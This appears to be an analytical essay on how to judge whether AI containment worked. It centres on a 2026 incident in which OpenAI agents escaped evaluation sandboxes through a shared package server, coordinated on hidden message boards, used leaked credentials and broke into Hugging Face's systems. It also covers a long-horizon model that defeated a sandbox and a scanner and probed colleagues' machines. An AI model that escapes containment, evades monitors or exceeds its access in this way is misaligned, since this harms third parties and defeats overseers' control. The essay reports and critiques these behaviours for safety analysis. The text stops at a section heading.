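# Judging whether AI containment worked after an incident or near miss

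## What containment is and what it can mean to say it worked

AI containment means keeping an AI system's actions and effects inside an environment that its operator has approved. The limits may be technical, such as cutting a test computer off from the internet, or rules about which accounts and tools the system can use. They matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, for instance by writing and running code. An agent that misunderstands its task can delete a file or send one to a stranger, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

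Developers usually train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox is one of several safeguards. A safeguard is any single measure that prevents, detects, stops or repairs unwanted action by a system, such as an alarm on unusual network traffic or a backup copy of a database. A breach is any action or effect of the system beyond the approved environment, whether or not harm follows. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and many breaches are too trivial to qualify.

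Observers can disagree about whether containment worked when an AI system gets past its limits and then stops. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that in the summer of 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Some observers conclude that the defences worked in an event like this because it ended, while others conclude that control had already been lost. Part of their disagreement is about the facts, but much of it is about how they use words.

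"Containment" also has more than one meaning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), uses "containing" for what responders do once a loss-of-control event is under way. Containment as defined above is the boundary that exists beforehand. A company can therefore truthfully say that it contained an incident that began with a failure of containment. Using "containment" only for the boundary and "stopping" for the later response is clearer.

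Containment also differs from alignment. The Indian Express article *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* separates research on alignment, or whether a system reliably pursues the goals its developers intended, from research on external control and security. Containment is a form of external control. It is meant to limit the damage when alignment has failed, so an agent's misbehavior does not by itself show that containment failed.

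### Four jobs of safeguards

Safeguards have four jobs: preventing a breach, detecting one that has occurred, stopping the system's activity, and helping people recover, which means undoing the damage and closing any way back in. Safeguards can do one of these jobs well and another badly in the same incident.

In one invented case, a company sets an agent to repair software overnight inside a sandbox. At 2 a.m. the agent reaches another department's file server, outside the approved environment, and leaves a copy of its work there. No alarm sounds. At 9 a.m. a clerk in that department finds an unfamiliar file and phones the test team, who realise what has happened and shut the agent down by 9:10. They delete the copy and close the incident. Three days later a routine audit finds a working login that the agent had created on the server.

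Prevention failed in this case, but stopping succeeded quickly. Detection is harder to score because the company's own monitoring found nothing, and the clerk who did notice, thanks to a tidy folder, was not a safeguard. Recovery failed until the audit because the login was a foothold, meaning access, credentials or files left behind that would let activity resume after a shutdown.

The company could now announce that it stopped the agent within ten minutes of learning about it, and a critic could reply that the agent was loose for seven hours and kept a key. Both statements are accurate. The seven hours are the time to detect, which runs from the first breach to the first alert or observation that the operator recognises as a sign of a breach. The ten minutes are the time to stop, which runs from that alert or observation to the confirmed end of the activity. An operator that publishes only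 the time to stop leaves out the longer and more worrying figure.

The jobs also depend on one another, because late detection can make a system harder to stop. Somani and colleagues warn that containment measures may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Late detection did not make the agent harder to stop in the server case, but we can't tell from the ten-minute figure whether that was because of good design or because the agent had no further use for the server.

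A finer sorting comes from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis that treats an operator and a system as a loop. The operator receives information about the system (feedback) and sends it orders, and some mechanism carries those orders out. The loop can break in four places:

- The operator has correct information and still gives an unsafe order.
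- The information is corrupted, late or wrong, and the order is unsafe for that reason.
- The order is right, but the mechanism fails to execute it or something blocks it on the way.
- The order arrives and the system does not respond as expected.

The server case is a failure of information. The people in charge had a working off switch all night but did not know they needed to use it. Better monitoring would have fixed this, but it would do little about a different kind of failure, in which an agent receives a stop order and carries on.

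### Barriers with holes

Engineers rarely rely on one safeguard. They put several in a row so that whatever gets past one will meet the next. The best-known account of how layered defences fail comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. He developed it in *Human Error* (1990) and gave it its familiar form in a 2000 *British Medical Journal* article.

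Reason compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move about. Some holes come from what he called active failures, which are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, sometimes years earlier, and that lie dormant until something exposes them. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up for a moment.

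The absence of harm is therefore weak evidence about the condition of the earlier barriers. Most single failures end harmlessly, which is the purpose of having layers, so we would expect a harmless outcome whether the earlier barriers were sound or badly flawed. A later barrier that holds also does not turn an earlier failure into a success, so the sandbox still counts as having failed despite the clerk's telephone call.

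People who build layered defences don't claim that each layer is perfect, so it is fair to judge the layers together by whether they prevented serious harm. Any verdict should therefore state whether it concerns one barrier or all of them. A verdict on all of them also has to account for how many were still intact.

Suppose a developer has four barriers that each fail one time in ten, and that the failures are independent. All four then fail together one time in 10,000. If an agent gets past three of them and the fourth holds, the developer can correctly say that the defence held. But once three barriers had failed, the chance of all four failing had risen from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

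Assuming that the barriers fail independently is optimistic. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards at once, such as a single stolen password that opens the sandbox and also silences the alarm. If such a fault occurs one time in a hundred and defeats all four barriers, the chance of total failure rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Adding a fifth barrier with the same weakness would barely change that chance. *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, a Common Dreams article, quotes the UN panel's brief on the events at OpenAI, which lists simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. These failures may not have had a common cause, but four layers failing in one incident is a reason to doubt that the layers were independent.

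### Three definitions of loss of control

Loss of control is less clearly defined than a breach. Broadly, it means that people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop a system, but published definitions differ on how complete and how lasting the loss must be. Three definitions from 2026 show the range.

The strictest definition is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The report describes these scenarios as hypothesised and deliberately concentrates on severe ones. Its definition was meant to identify a class of catastrophe for risk assessment, not to grade incidents.

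The UN panel, made up of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, wrote its definition with the earlier events at OpenAI in mind. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". The definition doesn't mention cost or permanence, so a loss of control could last only an afternoon.

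*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, emphasises outcomes. It describes a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes".

The table applies the three definitions to the server case and three variations on it. It uses a narrow reading of each definition, which requires people to have lost every ability on the list.

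| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN panel | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops within ten minutes of discovery; the team undoes all the damage | No | No | No |
| The same, but before discovery the agent has sent customer records to an outsider, who keeps them | No | No | Yes |
| The agent runs on outside the sandbox through two stop orders and halts at the third; the team undoes all the damage | No | Yes | No |
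| Only the closure of a whole data centre, at ruinous cost, ends the activity; the damage is permanent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the two middle rows, people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether control was lost. In one, the records leave the building, and the operator easily regains control of the agent but can never get the records back. In the other, the agent keeps running after two stop orders, which has no lasting effect but shows that the off switch is unreliable.

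Several ambiguities add to the difficulty, including the word "or". Read grammatically, "cannot direct, constrain or stop" means that people can do none of the three, and the table uses that reading. Many readers will take it to mean that losing any one of these abilities is enough. On that looser reading, the original server case arguably counts as loss of control under the UN definition, because the company did not constrain its agent for seven hours.

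Even then it only arguably counts, because "cannot" is ambiguous too. The company could have shut the agent down at 2:01 a.m. if it had known. It had control throughout if control means the power to stop the agent, but not until the telephone rang if control means a working loop, with information coming in and orders going out. The second view seems better for judging incidents, since the power to stop an agent doesn't protect anyone if nobody knows to use it, but the definitions don't settle the question.

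Tkeshelashvili and colleagues word their definition in two ways, which differ on what people must be able to restore. Their summary concerns reverting outcomes, while their introduction concerns reverting the system to a previous safe state. The lost customer records meet the summary's definition but not the introduction's, because the agent itself is easy to restore.

Other definitions fall within this range. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is near the strict end. Its definition covers systems that are outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control", including cases where people hand over control passively. An incident could meet this definition while it is going on but look misclassified a week later, because a path that is unclear at first may turn out to be short. The Hindustan Times is near the loose end, describing incidents in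 which a system acts outside its intended rules, goals or oversight and becomes difficult, but not necessarily impossible, to stop, steer or reverse.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) traces the confusion to the fact that work on loss of control often does not explain what control is or what exactly people lose. It also argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining any. For example, if an agent jams a company's network until nobody can run it, the company has lost control of the network even though the agent has not gained it. People who look only for a takeover can therefore wrongly conclude that control was intact.

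Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control. Until then, saying that control was or was not lost conveys little unless the speaker also says which definition they are using.

### What any verdict must answer

The same goes for a bare statement that containment worked. Five narrower questions can replace it, and any one of them can have a good answer while the others have bad ones.

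1. Did the boundary hold? Nothing that happens after a breach changes the answer to this one.
2. Who noticed? The operator's own monitoring, a bystander and a victim are very different answers, even if all three raise the alarm at the same minute.
3. What ended the activity? A stop order that takes effect is evidence of an ability to stop the system. An agent that halts because it has finished what it was doing is not.
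4. Did the system leave anything behind? Until somebody has looked for footholds, the end of the activity may be only a pause.
5. How near was worse harm? This depends on what the system could have reached and on how many barriers still stood in its way, and it is usually the hardest of the five to answer, because it concerns events that did not happen.

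## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, stage by stage

OpenAI and Hugging Face both published dated accounts of the July 2026 incident, so these questions can be answered in unusual detail. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network when staff began to shut the tests down on 19 July.

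Most of the chronology comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The report is the company's account of its own failure, but two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined how the agents behaved. All times are in UTC.

### One server behind every sandbox

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, and many of the sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them all use the same internal package server, which stores software components and fetches new ones from outside. The server therefore had the direct internet access that many of the sandboxes lacked. Many separate runs also logged in to it with the same credential.

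Other safeguards that might have compensated were not in place. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, because the test was meant to measure the most a model could do. The company also had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's later tests suggest the monitors would have raised the alarm in time if they had been running.

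The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents rarely gave up on these unsolved tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had in effect given very persistent agents some problems that may be unsolvable, and was relying on the sandbox to limit what they tried next.

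### Warnings in May and June

The first signs came from training runs rather than from the hacking test. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, agents in other runs found such notes and began to leave their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. The agents did not have to break anything, because they used the login OpenAI had given them, but it was still a breach because OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation from one another.

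By 26 May agents had also turned the server into a route to the internet. On the same day, in an unrelated run with limited web access, other agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed, and used those users' accounts to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this episode to the July intrusion, which happened more than six weeks later.

Around that date, almost as soon as the breach became serious, an internal team at OpenAI saw instances of unapproved internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not describe any subsequent order to stop or investigate, and the team's observations did not reach the leaders who would need them in July.

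On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders had already found agents using shared infrastructure to reach beyond their intended target, the software in each agent's own task. That advice can still reasonably be defended, because ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software, so signs of an attack from an ExploitGym run can look like normal test activity. In the hazard analysis that treats control as a loop, the operator gave an unsafe order despite having largely correct information. Two days later, agents gained a lasting ability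 to run their own programs on the server.

The introduction to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's post of the same day says they "should have", which puts slightly more blame on the company. The post's wording seems right for the June alert, because the responders had already found the two facts that mattered most.

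### An all-clear that lasted a day

This phase ended when heavy agent activity crashed the package server late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday in the United States. An alert followed on 5 July, and the responders who came to restore the server found a user account that no employee had authorised, along with other signs that agents had administrator-level control. Nobody had been looking for the agents. The outage led to their discovery, much as the stray file did in the invented server case.

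Responders took the server offline the same day, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server online by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

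Restarting them was in effect a judgement that containment had been restored. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, at most a day after the restart. By that afternoon, agents had a new message board running on the rebuilt server.

The repair fixed the vulnerabilities that responders knew about, but the agents found others. They had already compromised this server twice, once to reach the internet and once to gain administrator access to it, so a third success should not have been very surprising. Yet the sandboxes still shared the server as their link to the outside world, and OpenAI removed it from the research environment only after the alert of 19 July.

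According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response also did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication, although the internal team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had identified it on 27 June. The rebuild then happened to wipe the board. Without knowing about it, someone could mistake the compromise for the work of one run that had found one flaw, when many runs had been pooling their discoveries and closing that flaw gave much less reason to feel safe.

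The new server also could not undo what the models had learned. The agents that set up the second board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unapproved internet access were available.

The three failed attempts of 6 July were evidence only that certain requests no longer worked. OpenAI does not say whether anyone relied on that evidence. A better test would have had a capable agent look for any way out, because that was the threat the server faced.

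### The weekend at Hugging Face

On 9 July OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through the package server instead. By then agents were asking one another for ExploitGym material, and around that time several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. An agent also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login, and the application became an outside base for the later attack. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

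An agent first compromised Hugging Face's own production systems, the machines that run its live service, at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when it obtained secret data from one of them. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the production systems. Before the intrusion ended, they had run commands on 41 machines, gained full control of at least one, obtained administrator-level access to a connected cluster and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes most of this to the internal research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model with reduced safeguards, repeated parts of it.

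Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, partly from logs it retrieved from the outside base while fighting the intrusion. The figure comes from the summary in Hugging Face's 27 July reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Although the agents had got deep into the company's systems, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym.

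Prevention at Hugging Face failed in more than one place. Flaws in its dataset-processing software let the agents in, and an older configuration error then let them spread. As noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains, the error had given one shared account far too many rights, so a single stolen credential opened several internal clusters at once. The error is an example of what Reason called a latent condition. Some barriers held. Agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never entered the product, and the company found no tampering with public models or published software.

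Detection is harder to grade. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI-assisted system for sorting security signals flagged the compromise by linking several of them. But noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals during the attack and that nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals came early but the company was late to recognize the compromise. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company down.

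The last action in the reconstruction came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the first compromise and after the security team had cut network access. The agents' activity had already fallen by half on the Sunday, so the cut may not fully explain why it ended. Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It could shut the agents out of its own systems but had no way to switch them off, and when it published its disclosure it still did not know whose model was behind the attack.

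### OpenAI's alert and the leftover access

The agents were still running at OpenAI. On the morning of 13 July they had obtained a secret key that let them create administrator logins for the package server, and over the next six days they moved further into OpenAI's internal network. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

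At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's own network by accounts tied to the package server. The responders did not yet connect this activity with Hugging Face. They began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and broke out of the package server's container onto the machine running it. Any investigation takes time, but OpenAI could have done much of this one after the June alert.

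On the same day, in a separate run, agents from an internal model other than the two that had broken into Hugging Face found access material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server open to any user. They used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI says the model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next planned release, but had different later training.

This is the clearest foothold in the incident. A foothold can matter even if the system that left it never comes back. Another model picked this one up, and it needed no hidden connection with the first because both had access to the server where the material was left. Even if OpenAI had switched off the first model on 13 July, the way back in would have stayed open to the second.

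The connection between the two investigations emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then realised the two companies were dealing with the same incident. By then Hugging Face had told the FBI about the attack, according to Reuters reporting in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

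In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but the account did not mention that a team had seen unapproved internet access in May or that responders had let the run continue in June. A reader could easily have thought the activity was detected promptly.

### A shutdown in several steps

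Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By the end of the day, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from starting. It also cut back the research environment's outside connections and later removed the package server from it. 20 July is a fair date for the stop because the runs that had caused the trouble could no longer start.

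OpenAI shut down the models in stages. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind the intrusion and had locked away the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 28 July it told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version from the same model family, which staff had overlooked and which was still receiving a small amount of traffic.

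Nobody has reported that this checkpoint did any harm, so it would be a mistake to extend the whole incident to 29 July because of it. But this was the second time that month that OpenAI had treated a clean-up as complete before finding everything that needed cleaning up, and it happened while the whole company was paying attention.

### How long it took

The dates give four intervals, each of which somebody could fairly cite as a measure of OpenAI's response:

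- 55 days passed between the internal team's first observation, around 26 May, and the stop on 20 July.
- 23 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the stop.
- 12 days passed between the new breach on 8 July and the stop.
- 8 days passed between the first compromise of Hugging Face on 11 July and OpenAI's alert on 19 July.

The last figure means that OpenAI's alert came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, so OpenAI's monitoring played no part in ending it.

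The measured time to stop depends on when OpenAI first recognised a sign of a breach. If that was on 19 July, OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July breach and about one day to stop it. If it was in May, OpenAI detected the first breach almost at once but took 55 days to stop the activity for good. The May date seems better for judging the company as a whole, because the team that saw the internet access knew that the rules did not allow it. Counting only what senior staff knew would also reward a company for failing to pass on bad news.

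The 55 days cover two separate episodes, because responders took the package server offline on 5 July and agents did not regain internet access until 8 July. The first episode lasted at least 40 days and the second lasted 12. The pause shows that staff could act within hours once they accepted that something was wrong, which supports OpenAI's case on stopping but not its case on recovery.

The warnings also left time to act. The May observation came 46 days before the first compromise of Hugging Face, and the June alert 14 days before. Stopping the June run alone might have changed little, because agents in other runs could use the same server. But a proper investigation then could have found the full extent of the message board while the damage was still mostly inside OpenAI.

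The grades below cover the whole period from May to July. Each one rates all of a company's safeguards for a given job together, so a tool that worked does not earn a good grade if nobody acted on its output.

| Job | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | **Failed twice.** Agents reached the internet by 26 May and again on 8 July, a day at most after the restart. | **Failed for internal systems.** Barriers around public models and published software held. |
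| Detection | **Poor.** Staff saw signs in May and June, but the warnings did not lead to a stop. The July breach then went unrecognised for 11 days. | **Mixed.** The company's own tools flagged the intrusion, but only after earlier signals had gone unconnected. |
| Stopping | **Late, then mostly effective.** On-call staff let the run continue in June. After the alert of 19 July, responders blocked the test within about a day, but one checkpoint ran until 29 July. | **Good within its own systems.** The security team had cut network access by 13 July, within about 58 hours of the first compromise. It could not stop the agents at their source. |
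| Recovery | **Failed, then much better.** The repair of early July did not last, and another model used leftover access on 19 July. The clean-up from 20 July went much further. | **Good, on the company's own evidence.** It closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and found its published software clean. |

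## The view that a stopped incident shows layered safeguards working

A more forgiving way to grade an incident is to judge the barriers together, by whether they kept the harm small, and to judge the operator by whether it learned enough to fix the weakness. If sprinklers put out a fire in one room, few people would say the building's fire protection had failed.

A stricter standard would also create bad incentives. If every breach counted as a failure of containment, a developer that watches its agents closely would look worse than one that hardly checks, because it would find more breaches. It would then have a reason not to report them. It could avoid breaches altogether only by never giving its agents hard tasks or realistic access, and then it would learn nothing about how they behave under those conditions.

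### Where the view comes from

Computer security has long worked this way. Security teams "assume breach", meaning they plan as though an intruder will get in and spend money on alarms, internal barriers and backups as well as perimeter defences. Japan's AI Safety Institute applies the same thinking to organisations that use AI in their business. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) asks them to work from the premise that "incidents are inevitable".

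The guide contrasts preventive controls, which aim to keep incidents from happening, with detective controls, which aim to limit the damage once one has begun. The institute argues that nobody can identify all the risks beforehand because an AI system's behaviour can change while it is running, but it doesn't advise giving up on prevention. It also cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized firms had prepared emergency procedures.

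The institute assesses organisations on observability, which is how far people can see what a system is doing and why, and controllability, which is how far they can limit its effects. In early July OpenAI had fair controllability but poor observability. It could take the package server offline, but the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. According to the guide, organisations in this position tend to overreact, for instance by shutting down a whole system because they can't find the faulty part. OpenAI instead repaired too little, which is the worse mistake when the system may be dangerous.

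In one of the guide's invented scenarios, a company's planning agent reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction and orders an unauthorised shipment. In the bad version, staff notice only after the goods have left. In the good version, a monitoring system finds the instruction, blocks the order and suspends only the affected part of the agent's work. The managers are so reassured that they let the warehouse run unstaffed at night. The institute presents this as a success, but the managers have responded to one blocked order by removing another safeguard, the night staff.

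The emphasis on learning also comes from resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others developed in the 2000s. Its proponents judge an organisation by how well it anticipates, monitors, responds to and learns from disturbances, rather than by how few it has. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also advises policymakers to improve resilience.

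*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, concludes that accidents like the Hugging Face incident are "a gift" when people can work out what happened. The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that even flawless management cannot prevent accidents in very complex systems. The essay compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread out of control and hit about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. System administrators improvised a defence, and the scare led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team.

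Neither precedent is wholly reassuring. Perrow argued that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies, and the essay disagrees with him there. The people fighting the worm succeeded partly because a few of them happened to know one another's phone numbers. The first response team had four part-time workers, and it took until about 2005 to build a patchy international network of such teams.

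### Who applies it to the events of 2026

In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos applies this view to Hugging Face's defence. He argues that the attack was loud, that existing detections caught it, and that this is early evidence that old security disciplines work against machines as well as people. Sophos sells such defences, and McKerchar wrote before Hugging Face or OpenAI had published a detailed timeline. "Caught" now seems generous, because several of Hugging Face's tools had produced signals that nobody connected in time. McKerchar does not credit OpenAI's safeguards, and writes that the isolation around the models was weaker than everyone had assumed.

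SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Niraj Naidu of Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, drew on the same events to advise firms to assume that static preventive controls will not hold against adaptive agents. This advice is about where to spend money, and it doesn't depend on anyone's safeguards having worked in July.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and does not claim it as a success. Dean Ball, the company's vice-president of strategic futures, found it "exceptionally troubling" that agents had operated undetected for weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. But OpenAI comes close to saying that layered safeguards worked in a quieter episode, which it disclosed on 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

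### The long-horizon model

This episode involved an internal OpenAI model built to work on its own for very long periods, the same model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company let its own staff use the model in a limited, monitored way and then saw behaviour that its tests had not captured.

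In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had orders to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model got past the scanner while telling the user what it was doing.

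Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step, so the sandbox had looked secure partly because no model had tried for long to get past it. Its record was therefore a poor guide to whether it would contain a more persistent model.

OpenAI paused internal use after several incidents of this kind. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. The most important change was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, because each step of an unacceptable plan can look harmless by itself. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

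To test the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. This resembles a replay test, in which a developer runs a safeguard on the records of a past incident to see whether it would have reacted. But in OpenAI's test the model acted afresh each time and might not try the same thing again. OpenAI reports, without publishing counts, that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and it judged all the misses to be of low severity.

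It did describe three of the misses. In one, the model opened a second coding session with a setting that skips approval prompts, which the task didn't require. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines, but failed. In the third, its commands kept hanging, so it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

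"Low severity" fairly describes what happened in these cases, but it describes the attempts less well. The last one did no damage because of a time-out, and a model that tries to get into its colleagues' systems for no reason is doing a smaller version of what the July agents did.

OpenAI nevertheless restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of renewed use. OpenAI chose the test cases, rated the misses and decided what counted as serious, so all of this is its own assessment. The test cases came from known failures, so they could show whether OpenAI had learned from those failures but not whether the monitor would catch new ones. Publishing the misses counts in OpenAI's favour, because outsiders would otherwise have had only its word that they were minor.

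The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon wrote that taking down a well-loved system for more testing "bodes quite well for safety", in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his Substack, thezvi. Roon has a point about the difficulty of pausing a useful system. Many organisations readily promise such a pause but struggle to carry it out, and OpenAI did carry this one out.

### Responding well after a failure

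Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on AI news, also gave OpenAI credit for the pause and for its candour. But in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* he rejected the claim that the episode showed a healthy system. He wrote that the old safeguards had caught the model only after it acted, and that OpenAI did not explain why they had not caught it earlier or how the new ones would catch behaviour nobody had anticipated. The model was also still trying to get round its limits, and OpenAI had mostly become better at catching the attempts, so he expects smarter models to find gaps in the monitoring. He thinks using each incident to find the underlying problem can work, but that a developer that keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb".

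OpenAI did train the model to behave better and reports that it stayed aligned through longer sessions, so the criticism that it only patched the problem is a little harsh. But the company gave no figures for how often the model still tries to get around its restrictions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better safeguards.

Mowshowitz made the same distinction in August, after OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Joshua Saxe, an AI security researcher, argued that the company was following its own interest, since nobody wants to train models that hack their containers and create legal liability. "This is the system working," he wrote. Mowshowitz replied on thezvi that this was "not the same as the system working", because OpenAI had long taken less care than even a selfish company should and had then moved towards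 the right amount under pressure.

Saxe and Mowshowitz disagree partly about what counts as part of the system. Saxe in effect treats commercial and legal pressure as another layer of defence. It may well be one, but in this case it took effect only after agents had broken into another company, and legal liability usually requires some damage. Mowshowitz therefore has the stronger argument, at least on whether the safeguards had worked.

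The usual reply is that safeguards improve only through failures like these. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do in real use, and it found that improving on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour afterwards. Its response to the July incident was much larger. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

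OpenAI also adopted a new rule for responding to alarms, which Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. When the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, which reverses the burden of proof, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June would have had to show that the alarm was false, which they could not have done.

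The claim that people learn about such weaknesses only from failures is still too strong. An ordinary review could have found that many runs shared one login and that the monitors did not cover the hacking tests, without an intrusion at another company. Failures are more useful for revealing behaviour that people did not foresee, such as agents leaving notes for one another.

Safeguards that stop an agent can also help agents learn to evade them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, asked what happens to a training run after the monitor shuts down one misbehaving agent. If training continues without that agent's work, it may favour behaviour that the monitor fails to notice. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this and still had many details to work out. CyberScoop's *What the Hugging Face breach reveals about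 defense* raises the related problem that an agent whose actions are blocked can use each refusal as information for its next attempt.

### When a stop counts in the view's favour

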